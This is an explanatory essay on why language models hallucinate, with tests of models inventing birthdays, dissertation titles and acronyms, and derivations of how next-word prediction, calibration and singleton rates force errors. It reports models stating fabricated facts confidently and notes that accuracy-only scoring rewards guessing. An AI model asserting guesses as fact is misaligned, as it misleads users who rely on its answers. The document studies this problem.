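# Why language models guess: next-word prediction, missing information and hallucination

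## How language models are trained and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It answers most everyday questions correctly but also produces fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a small test. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the strongest openly available models, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a day and month, with the condition "If you know". In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

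At most one of the three different dates can be correct, so at least two were wrong. The prompt also allowed for not answering, but all three responses gave a date. Two days earlier, Kalai and colleagues had asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, from Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT, with three different years. None of the titles or years was correct. For the version of the work published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked newer models what the obscure acronym "PGGB" stands for. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong.

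Examples like these show that the error happens, but not how often. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a larger test, in which 57 models were given 200 invented species names and a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 responses, 66 per cent were "NA" and 33.6 per cent classified the non-existent species as though it were real. For individual models, the rate of such classifications ranged from 0.5 per cent (gpt-5-nano) to 92 per cent (llama-3.2-3b-instruct). Both are small models, so size alone does not explain the spread.

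### From text to base model to assistant

A language model does not process text letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words; DeepSeek's software, for instance, cuts "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

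p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore attach little importance to the fact that models produce one word at a time, which human speakers also do.

To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. This random drawing, called sampling, probably explains the three different birthdays. If the model spreads its probability over many dates, each run is likely to produce a different one. Developers can turn off the randomness and always take the most probable token. The same question would then get the same date every time, but that date would still be a guess, so sampling doesn't explain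 why the model guesses at all.

The procedure also has no built-in way to leave an answer blank. It must always produce a next token, and "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, which appears only if the model gives it enough probability. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary that accompanied the paper, sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, which decline to give an answer. The birthday prompt gave the model the option to abstain, but all three responses were errors.

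The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers of which DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This procedure reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. As OpenAI points out, the text has no labels that mark statements as true or false. The model is therefore trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. Pretraining text also stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and events after it do not affect the parameters.

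Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the mechanism as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. That is accurate but incomplete, because for a fact that the training text repeats thousands of times, the most plausible continuation is usually also the true one. The two diverge when the training text contains little relevant information.

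Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training done after pretraining. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Post-training can make "I don't know" more likely where it is appropriate, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But the chatbots that produced the errors above had all been post-trained.

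### Plausible, false and stated as fact

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. This definition excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and lucky guesses, which are true. It also excludes a response such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps June", even if June is wrong, because the model does not state June as fact.

Researchers have been careless about that last condition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35 per cent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count hedged answers together with flat assertions.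 Kim and colleagues call a response confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty. By this definition, a response that states a date without a hedge is confident even if the model gave that date a probability of one in a hundred and drew it by chance.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the term entered work on language models through machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. It came to mean factual error only as models became more general. Several related kinds of output are still called hallucinations or resemble them.

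Researchers still use the older sense of "hallucination" for output that contradicts a supplied text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that TechCorp's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the model's summary states that TechCorp exceeded expectations. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. An error that can't be checked against the prompt, such as a wrong birthday for Kalai, is an extrinsic one. The TechCorp summary is false and plausible, but missing information cannot be the cause, because the correct information was in the prompt.

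The same holds for reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct number is 1, and the question contains everything needed to find it. Kalai and colleagues class this error as an intrinsic hallucination too, though in everyday terms it is a miscount.

Repeated misconceptions are harder to separate from hallucinations. A model that says people use only ten per cent of their brains is stating a plausible falsehood as fact, so the definition covers it. But the model is reproducing a claim that many people have written, whereas there is no sign that anyone ever wrote that Kalai's birthday is 15 June. Better training text would remove the brain claim, though it would supply the birthday only if someone had published it.

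A lie requires knowledge of the truth. The standard example, used in University of Kent's *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, is a politician who wants the public to believe something the politician knows to be false. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates on three runs, which does not fit well with the idea that it had the right date and withheld it. Fiction also differs from hallucination, because it is not presented as fact. If a user asks for a story about an invented detective, the model can give her a birthday of 15 June without claiming that the date is true of anyone.

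### False about the world, or unsupported by the text

Whether the brain example counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. A hallucination can be defined as a false statement about the world or as a statement that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for the second definition and use the word "factuality" for correctness about the world.

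Bang and colleagues give examples of outputs that meet one standard but fail the other. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it is consistent with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. In the second, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so they count it as a hallucination. A third output, a confident description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, fails both standards.

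The standard of support is useful because it separates a model that is out of date from one that fabricates, and the two problems have different remedies. Abstention prevents fabrication without adding any knowledge, while looking facts up can bring an old model up to date. But the standard is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that using popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA under this standard would require evidence that the model's training data contains the answer to every question, and that such evidence is generally lacking. Another weakness is that a false answer harms a user who relies on it even if the training data supports it.

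Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as false statements, but their mathematical argument also applies if hallucinations are defined as statements the training data doesn't support. This is because they assume the training data contains no errors. Entirely true text cannot support a false statement, so under this assumption every false statement is also unsupported. Real training data does contain errors, which is why the brain claim is both false and supported.

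To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports hallucinations should specify a reference that determines what is true, which part of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. In their example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Such disagreements rarely arise over birthdays and dissertation titles, which is one reason they make good test cases.

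### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". In psychiatry, it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus (*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 2026), and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false stories that fill gaps in a patient's memory without any intent to deceive. That fits the birthday test fairly well, though Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist however the question is reworded. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for its truth. They argue that a program cannot have that concern, so the label fits its output. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks that models can bullshit but need not if they have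 appropriate guardrails. Another complaint is that "hallucination" humanises software. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, warns that attributing agency to programs can shift blame away from the people who build and use them. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's mistakes. Their objection is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues are probably right that "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace, and no statistical argument about its causes depends on the name.

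### Two claims about the cause

Kalai and colleagues claim that next-word prediction rewards guessing, and that models keep guessing because they are scored on accuracy alone (binary grading). Some researchers who study machine creativity claim instead that hallucination comes from favouring novelty over usefulness. In their view, pushing a model towards original output makes it produce falsehoods, while pushing it towards useful output makes it repeat what it has memorised.

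## What the next-word objective rewards when information is missing

Kalai and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete system trained on text without errors. It should spell correctly, but it may still invent a date when it completes "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" if that birthday is not in the text. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises, and conclude that next-word prediction inadvertently rewards guessing. This is partly right, because the loss favours a model that will produce false dates, but it does not favour a confident bet on any one of them.

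### The loss and where it is lowest

Let q(x) be the probability that a model gives to a text x, and let p(x) be the frequency of x in the source that supplies the training text. The cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of q over texts from that source:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The sum runs over all possible texts. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. The loss on a text is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it 1/2, and 4.61 nats if it gave it 1/100. The loss is infinite if the model gave the text probability 0, so a model must leave some probability on any text that might turn up.

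The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. Kalai and Vempala (2024) conclude in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting the next token and modelling whole documents are the same objective.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities, q, equal the frequencies in the text, p. Moving a small amount of probability, ε, from continuation a to continuation b raises the loss by about ε × p(a)/q(a) and lowers it by about ε × p(b)/q(b). The move therefore reduces the loss overall whenever the model underrates b relative to a. Such moves stop helping only when p/q is the same for every continuation, and that ratio must be 1 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's probabilities, so it has no other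 low point.

Even there the loss is not zero. What remains is the entropy of the text, H(p), which measures how unpredictable the text is to a model that has the frequencies exactly right. Any other model pays an additional amount, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Actual training stops short of a perfect match, but a weaker kind of agreement is much easier to reach. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the model's probabilities for a group of texts, A, by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total 1. They show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has the size |q(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the total probability the model gives the group and the group's actual frequency. Their group is the texts whose probability exceeds a certain threshold, but the algebra is the same for any group. If the model gives a group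 too much or too little total probability, changing s slightly would lower the loss, and training should make that change. This agreement between probabilities and frequencies is a form of calibration.

Neither formula refers to truth, because p(x) is only how often people write x.

### A birthday that is not in the training text

The following example is invented. After the words "X was born on", 99 per cent of texts give one of 365 dates and 1 per cent continue with "an unknown date". The writers make no mistakes, and birthdays fall evenly over the year. X is someone whose birthday does not appear in the training text. All the texts in the world that date X's birth give the same date, but the model has nothing from which to work out which one. The best available prediction is the pattern across people in general, which is 0.99/365, or about 0.27 per cent, for each date and 1 per cent for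 "an unknown date". The expected loss of this prediction is

0.99 × ln(365/0.99) + 0.01 × ln(1/0.01) ≈ 5.90 nats

The table compares it with two alternatives, one that mostly abstains and one that bets on a single date.

| Model in the invented example | Probability on dates | Probability on "an unknown date" | Expected loss (nats) | Chance that a sampled completion is a false date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
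| Matches the frequencies | 99%, spread evenly | 1% | 5.90 | 98.7% |
| Mostly abstains | 10%, spread evenly | 90% | 8.12 | 10.0% |
| Bets on one date | 90% on one date, 9% on the other 364 | 1% | 8.25 | 98.7% |

The abstaining model does badly because 99 texts in 100 continue with a date, and it gives the actual date only a tenth of the matching model's probability. The betting model does very well for the one person in 365 who was born on the chosen day, but for nearly everyone else whose text gives a date, it gives the actual date about an eleventh of the matching model's probability. The loss therefore penalizes both abstaining and betting confidently.

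But the rate of false dates, in the last column, does not follow the loss. The model with the lowest loss produces false dates exactly as often as the betting model and about ten times as often as the abstaining one. Pretraining selects for low loss and does not take the rate of false dates into account.

A model can avoid errors by always responding "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call such a model degenerate because it fails at the basic task of matching the distribution of text. In the example, its loss would be infinite because it would give probability 0 to the first text that contained a date. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) put its miscalibration close to 1, the maximum. The model in the table that mostly abstains does little better. It gives "an unknown date" a probability of 90 per cent, compared with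 1 per cent in the text, so the slope of its loss is 0.89, and training would quickly move probability back to the dates.

At the other extreme, a model that matched the text person by person would put 99 per cent on X's real birthday. Its loss would be only 0.06 nats, and if the text had no errors, it would produce no false dates. A model that has the fact always scores better than one that guesses, because 5.90 nats is the lowest loss possible without the fact. But Kalai and colleagues note that matching the text perfectly would require a prohibitive amount of training text.

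### What "rewards guessing" can mean

The claim that pretraining rewards guessing may mean that the model has to predict every token, which is true because the loss scores each one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that training "incentivizes hallucination" because models are "always supposed to give a guess for the next word". But this kind of guess is a list of probabilities rather than an answer, and a model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 0.27 per cent is not overconfident. Having to give every string some probability also doesn't explain how often models produce falsehoods. As Kalai and Vempala observe, a model that does so is bound to produce a falsehood sometimes, but falsehoods will be rare if their probability is tiny.

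*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further. It compares models to pupils who answer every exam question because a blank gets no marks, and says that in training "guessing incorrectly isn't punished". That is true of an exam without negative marking but not of cross-entropy, under which the loss is 2.35 nats higher for the bet on a single date than for the even spread. In pretraining, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, not on a single answer. In the essay's own example, a sentence breaks off after "my friend Mr.", and the best single guess is Smith. A pupil who had to name someone would write Smith every time, but a model trained on cross-entropy does best if it gives each surname a probability that matches how often the name appears in such sentences. The essay is right, though, that training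 pushes a model towards its best available estimate and not towards silence.

A model trained to predict the next word learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as writers did in similar places, which is seldom. People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely publish a sentence about it, so the training text almost never records that they don't know. Kalai and Vempala remark that a completion such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely after training on text that contains no such retractions.

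Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that error-free training text with abstentions included would resolve most hallucinations. In their mathematical model of arbitrary facts, a text either answers a question correctly, with a probability specific to that question, or abstains. Their analysis allows for many abstentions. If half the texts in the birthday example abstained instead of 1 per cent, a matching model would still give a false date for an unseen person 49.9 per cent of the time. It would also abstain half the time about people whose birthdays it had learned, because writers abstained about them too.

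The main problem with abstentions in training text is that they don't reliably occur where the training set lacks the answer. In the original example, "an unknown date" has a probability of 1 per cent after the name of someone whose birthday the training text repeats a thousand times, and also after the name of someone whose birthday it never gives. A model can do a little better by using clues. Texts about medieval people often state that the date of birth is unknown, so a model that matches the text should abstain more after a medieval-looking name. But it would then be reproducing gaps in historians' knowledge. Plenty of people know a living stranger's birthday, and nothing in how they write about it shows that the date is missing from a particular training set.

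"Guessing" can refer to what happens when the program samples. Before sampling, the model's probability is spread evenly over 365 dates, with about 0.27 per cent on each. The program then picks one and produces a sentence such as "X was born on 14 March". A reader would call that sentence confident, but it would read the same whether the date's probability was 0.27 or 99 per cent. The loss rewarded an accurate spread of probability, not confidence about 14 March, and the sampling step turned that spread into a flat statement.

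### Taking the likeliest token still gives a date

Always taking the most probable token, instead of drawing one at random, makes false statements slightly more common in the example. Suppose that writers put the month first and that each month is one token. The 99 per cent that belongs to dates divides into about 8 per cent for each month, while "an", the first word of "an unknown date", has 1 per cent. The program therefore always picks a month and then a day, and never abstains. The resulting date is wrong for 364 people in 365, or 99.7 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature, which concentrates sampling on the likelier tokens, moves the output in the same direction.

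This happens even though "an unknown date" has a probability of 1 per cent and any single date has only 0.27 per cent. About thirty dates start with the same month, so their probabilities add up at the first token, making a month the likelier start. A program that compared complete continuations and chose the likeliest would abstain about X. It would also give the right date for someone whose birthday the model had learned, since that date would have a probability of 99 per cent. In this example, then, the model's probabilities distinguish a known birthday from an unknown one, but the token-by-token procedure doesn't use that difference.

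Comparing whole continuations, however, is a remedy only if writers abstain more than once in 366 texts and use the same words when they do. If the 1 per cent were split equally among four phrasings, such as "an unknown date" and "a date nobody recorded", each would have 0.25 per cent and be less probable than any date. Many questions also have far fewer than 365 possible answers. If the missing fact were which of two towns X was born in, each town would have nearly half the probability, far more than any realistic share for abstention.

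### Writers who knew and models that do not

Most people who write "X was born on" know the date, because they were at the birth, have met X or have a document in front of them, so they have no reason to hedge. A model that learns to imitate their sentences also learns to write without hedging, because that is a regular pattern, but it can't learn a date it has never seen.

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes this mismatch in general terms. Behaviour cloning trains a program to give the highest possible probability to what human demonstrators did, and the post treats language-model pretraining as a scaled-up version of it. If the demonstrators have more common-sense knowledge than the program, they will seldom ask questions about common sense, and the program will learn to ask just as seldom, although it needs the answers more. When it has to act, it guesses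 the missing information and behaves as confidently as a person who had observed it.

A one-line formula makes the point precise. Let h stand for the information that the writer had and the model lacks:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling a text x from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random and then writing as someone who knew that value to be true would write. In the birthday example, h is X's birthday, so sampling a completion from the matching model is equivalent to picking one of 365 days at random and then imitating a writer who knows that X was born on that day. Such a writer states the day without qualification 99 times out of 100.

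The post adds that after this kind of failure, nothing in the output shows which information was missing. It also describes the reverse case, in which a program with more information than the demonstrators collects facts it doesn't need and then acts as if it lacked them. The birthday example is a mild form of this, since a model that has learned a birthday still writes "an unknown date" 1 per cent of the time, as often as the writers did.

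In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind work through a small example in which every probability can be calculated. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told. The model's predictions are as good as they could be. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it has the expert's choice, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

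The same model does badly in the expert's place. It chooses each box half the time, so it finds the frog half the time. It also predicts the prize with certainty after choosing a box, because the opened box always held the prize in the records. Ortega and colleagues correct this second error by treating the model's own choice as an intervention, meaning an event that carries no evidence about where the prize is. The predicted chance of a prize then drops to 1/2, which is right. In language models, the uncorrected error is one way a false statement can lead to others later in the text. The correction doesn't improve the choice itself, which is still random because the model lacks the expert's information. When Ortega and colleagues let the model observe the prize's location, imitating the expert works perfectly.

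In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that larger models will not overcome the problem, at least if they learn from more of the same data. Their example is a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall and who always makes a profit. A model that learns from the trades alone buys or sells at random and loses as often as it gains. A larger model could not predict the trades any better, because the data don't include the trader's signal. They apply the same reasoning to language models, where the people who wrote the training text relied partly on information that the model cannot access. They find that further training on the model's own outputs can help, but their experiments used small models in simple games, so the extension to language models rests on their argument.

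Birthdays also differ from boxes and stocks because they stay the same. In the box game, the prize is hidden again each round, so old records never reveal its next location, whereas a single new text could supply X's birthday. More data helps with facts like this when it includes them, but it doesn't change how the model behaves about people whose birthdays are still absent.

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the fitting of the text distribution itself, rather than to badly chosen openings such as "X was born on", which leaves little room for anything but a date. Letting the model choose its own opening would not solve the problem. People mostly begin the sentence "X was born on" when they can finish it, but a model writing from scratch begins it about as often as they do, including for people whose birthdays it has never encountered. In those cases, it imitates the writers'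 choice of what to write about without having the knowledge that guided their choice.

### Predicting a sentence and producing one

Even probabilities that are as good as the available information allows can cause harm, depending on how they are used. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins "had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" because of its excellent reviews. A phone keyboard can use a language model to suggest words as someone types this sentence. After "tuna", it is helpful to offer both "sandwich" and "salad", because both are likely and the person typing knows what Alexa ate and picks the right one.

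When the model writes the sentence by itself, it uses the same probabilities to produce a plausible name, dish, restaurant, day and reason. But nobody is choosing the words to match what happened. Almost every sentence made up this way would be false, even with good grammar and a sensible choice of restaurant, because far more lunches could have taken place than did.

Any language model can both predict text and generate it. Prediction requires giving each plausible continuation the right probability, while generation requires selecting one. When the continuations are rival claims about a fact, at most one of them is true. The birthday model would work well in a keyboard, where it could suggest all twelve months to a writer who knows which is correct. It produces false dates only when the month is selected from its predictions without such a writer.

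Pretraining optimises a model to predict text, and developers then build it into a product meant to state facts. Kalai and Vempala describe a tension between factuality and predictive accuracy, and derive from it a lower bound on how often a well-calibrated model must state falsehoods. They suggest that even an ideal, superintelligent model should be expected to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

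### Can a loss that favours honest probabilities reward dishonesty?

A natural objection is that next-word prediction cannot train models to bluff, because it rewards honest probabilities. Its objective, cross-entropy, is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities that the evidence supports. Exaggeration worsens the expected score, as it did for the model that bet on one date.

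The objection is correct about the probabilities, and it counts against the phrase "rewards confident guessing" as a description of pretraining. But people who read a chatbot's answer don't see the probabilities. Kalai and Vempala explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Suppose a television station replaced each of those forecasts with a random draw, announcing "It will rain tomorrow" 30 per cent of the time and "It will be dry tomorrow" the rest of the time. Its announcements would be wrong 42 per cent of the time, even though the forecasts were calibrated and nobody meant to deceive anyone.

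Second, the model's probabilities describe text. The 1 per cent on "an unknown date" is an accurate forecast of how often people write those words, not the chance that the model lacks the fact. In X's case, the model certainly lacks it. Santosh Vempala made much the same point in a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, describing pretrained models as calibrated but unable to "tell fact from fiction".

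This also explains why two sources seem to disagree about calibration. Kalai and colleagues derive it from the cross-entropy loss, whereas *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* says the imitation objective does not encourage it at all. Kalai and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies in text, while the post compares how assertively a program behaves with how much information it has. A model can pass the first comparison and fail the second, as the matching model in the birthday example does.

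If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, developers could try to show them to the user. This would work well for birthdays, because everyone knows that a person has only one, so an even spread over 365 dates must reflect ignorance. In general, though, a spread is ambiguous. The surnames after "my friend Mr." vary because people have different friends, and a model that spreads its probability over them may have nothing left to learn. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a basic difficulty, because a model's probabilities do not separate real variation in the answers from a lack of knowledge about them.

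Johnson and colleagues address this by training the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and letting it use one answer while it predicts the other. The first answer doesn't help predict the second if the answers vary at random, but it does help if the model lacks a fact that the first answer supplies. For X, the probability of 14 March would jump from 0.27 per cent to 99 per cent once another text had given that date, and the size of the jump measures how much the model was missing. In tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation with a partial view, the method estimated gaps in knowledge better than existing techniques did. However, it needs two independent answers to each question, and ordinary pretraining text isn't sorted into such pairs.

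## Facts seen only once and the lower bound on error

In the birthday example, the model that matched the text gave a false date for an unseen person 98.7 per cent of the time. Its overall error rate would depend on how often it wrote about unseen people, who are hard to count because they are missing from the data. An old statistical method can still estimate their share, and Kalai and Vempala used it to put a lower bound on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods.

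### Calibration and the gap δ

The example of the weather forecaster comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid, whose 1982 standard requires that it rain on 60 per cent of the days given a 60 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. A weaker standard requires only that the average forecast, on days when the forecast exceeds a chosen threshold, match the share of those days with rain. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 per cent on half of all days and 80 per cent on the rest, and it rains on 70 per cent of both kinds of day. This forecaster fails Dawid's standard but passes the weaker one at a threshold of 50 per cent, because the average forecast is 70 per cent. Neither standard measures skill, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day meets both.

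Kalai and colleagues need only the weaker kind of agreement. For a question with |E| possible wrong answers, their threshold is a probability of 1/|E|, which is 1/364 for a birthday. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each date slightly less than that. The responses above the threshold, which form a group A, are therefore the ones that the model favours over a blind guess. The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model, q, gives this group and the group's frequency in the text, p:

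δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

In the birthday example, δ is 0 for the model that matches the frequencies, 0.89 for the one that mostly abstains and about 0.90 for the one that bets on a single date. Anyone with the model and the training text can estimate δ by comparing the share of training examples whose probability under the model is above the threshold with the same share for the model's own outputs.

Pretraining tends to make δ small for the reason given in the previous section: if δ is not 0, rescaling the group's probabilities by some factor s lowers the loss. Written out, the loss after rescaling is

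L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) q(A))

The term with ln s appears because a share p(A) of the texts became s times as probable, and the last term appears because all the probabilities must again add up to 1. At s = 1 the slope is q(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If a model gives the group a probability of 30 per cent but the group makes up 20 per cent of the texts, choosing s = 0.58 corrects the total and lowers the loss by about 0.026 nats. Training can find this improvement only if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Since δ measures only the error in the group's total probability, it can be small even when there are large errors within the group.

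### Estimating what is missing

Suppose a training set consists of ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Three are about Ana, two about Ben, two about Cleo, and one each about Dev, Eli and Fay. The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence from the same source is about someone who isn't in the training set. Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the size of the sample, a method I. J. Good published in 1953. Here the estimate is 3/10, or 30 per cent.

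This works because we can remove each sentence in turn and check whether the other nine cover the same person. They do for the seven sentences about Ana, Ben and Cleo, but not for the three about Dev, Eli and Fay. So in three cases out of ten, a sentence from outside a sample of nine introduced a new person. The estimate is very rough for ten sentences, but it improves quickly as the sample grows. An estimate from a million examples lies within about half a percentage point of the missing mass with 95 per cent probability, according to the inequality that Kalai and colleagues use in the supplement to the *Nature* version.

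The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate. It is a share of sentences, not people, so it is 30 per cent in the sample even though half of the six people appear only once.

A model with a perfect memory would get Dev, Eli and Fay right, because their birthdays are in the data. They matter because when many people appear only once in the data, there are probably many more who don't appear at all. Real models do forget things they have seen once, which adds errors that the bound does not count.

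### The argument of 2024

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes without a prompt. Each document in its training data contains at most one "factoid", their word for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. Their argument depends on four premises.

The facts are arbitrary in the sense that, once the training data is fixed, every factoid outside it is equally likely to be true. The data therefore gives no reason to prefer one unseen claim about someone's lunch over another. In the strongest version of this assumption, unseen factoids also have equal expected frequencies.

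The training data is free of errors, and every true factoid has some chance of appearing in it. These conditions make the result stronger because they rule out bad data as the explanation.

Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, as with the lunches that Alexa Wilkins might have eaten.

Finally, the model is calibrated on pieces of information rather than on words. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with trigram models, an older technology that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish, so they seldom state a plausible falsehood.

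Now suppose the missing mass is 30 per cent, so that three in ten future documents will state a fact that the training data lacks. A calibrated model has to devote about 30 per cent of its output to unseen factoids. (It could in principle shift some of this to facts it has seen by giving both the same probability, but the proof shows that the effect is tiny when unseen factoids are so much more numerous.) The model has no means of picking out the true ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the 30 per cent consists of falsehoods. Replacing the unknown missing mass with the singleton rate gives a bound that holds with 99 per cent probability for any training method:

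hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is a stricter measure than δ because it compares the model with the text at many probability levels instead of at a single threshold.

The bound applies separately to different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to articles usually occur more than once, because even papers that nobody cites tend to appear on their authors' CVs, institutional pages and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent references. Invented references are still a notorious kind of hallucination, and one group of lawyers was fined $5,000 over them. Kalai and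 Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

### The theorem with prompts and abstentions

The 2024 bound does not cover a user who asks a question or a model that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both. In their setting, every question has a fixed set of possible answers. One of them is correct, and chance picks it with equal probability for each answer and independently of all other questions. The training text either gives that answer or abstains, at a rate specific to the question. With at least 99 per cent probability, any training method then produces a model for which

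err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model gives a false answer, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that have exactly one answered example, divided by N. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a person with one dated text and five that read "unknown" is still a singleton.
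- min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses, namely the correct answer and abstention.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The whole term with √N allows for chance in the sample.
- δ is the calibration gap.

If the training data never answers a question, nothing in training depends on the correct answer. The central step of the proof is therefore to treat that answer as if it were chosen at random after training. Each of the 365 dates is then equally likely to be right, whatever the model has learned, so any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining more often than the training text does, but that increases δ. The full proof makes this argument exact by connecting generating answers with classifying them as valid or invalid.

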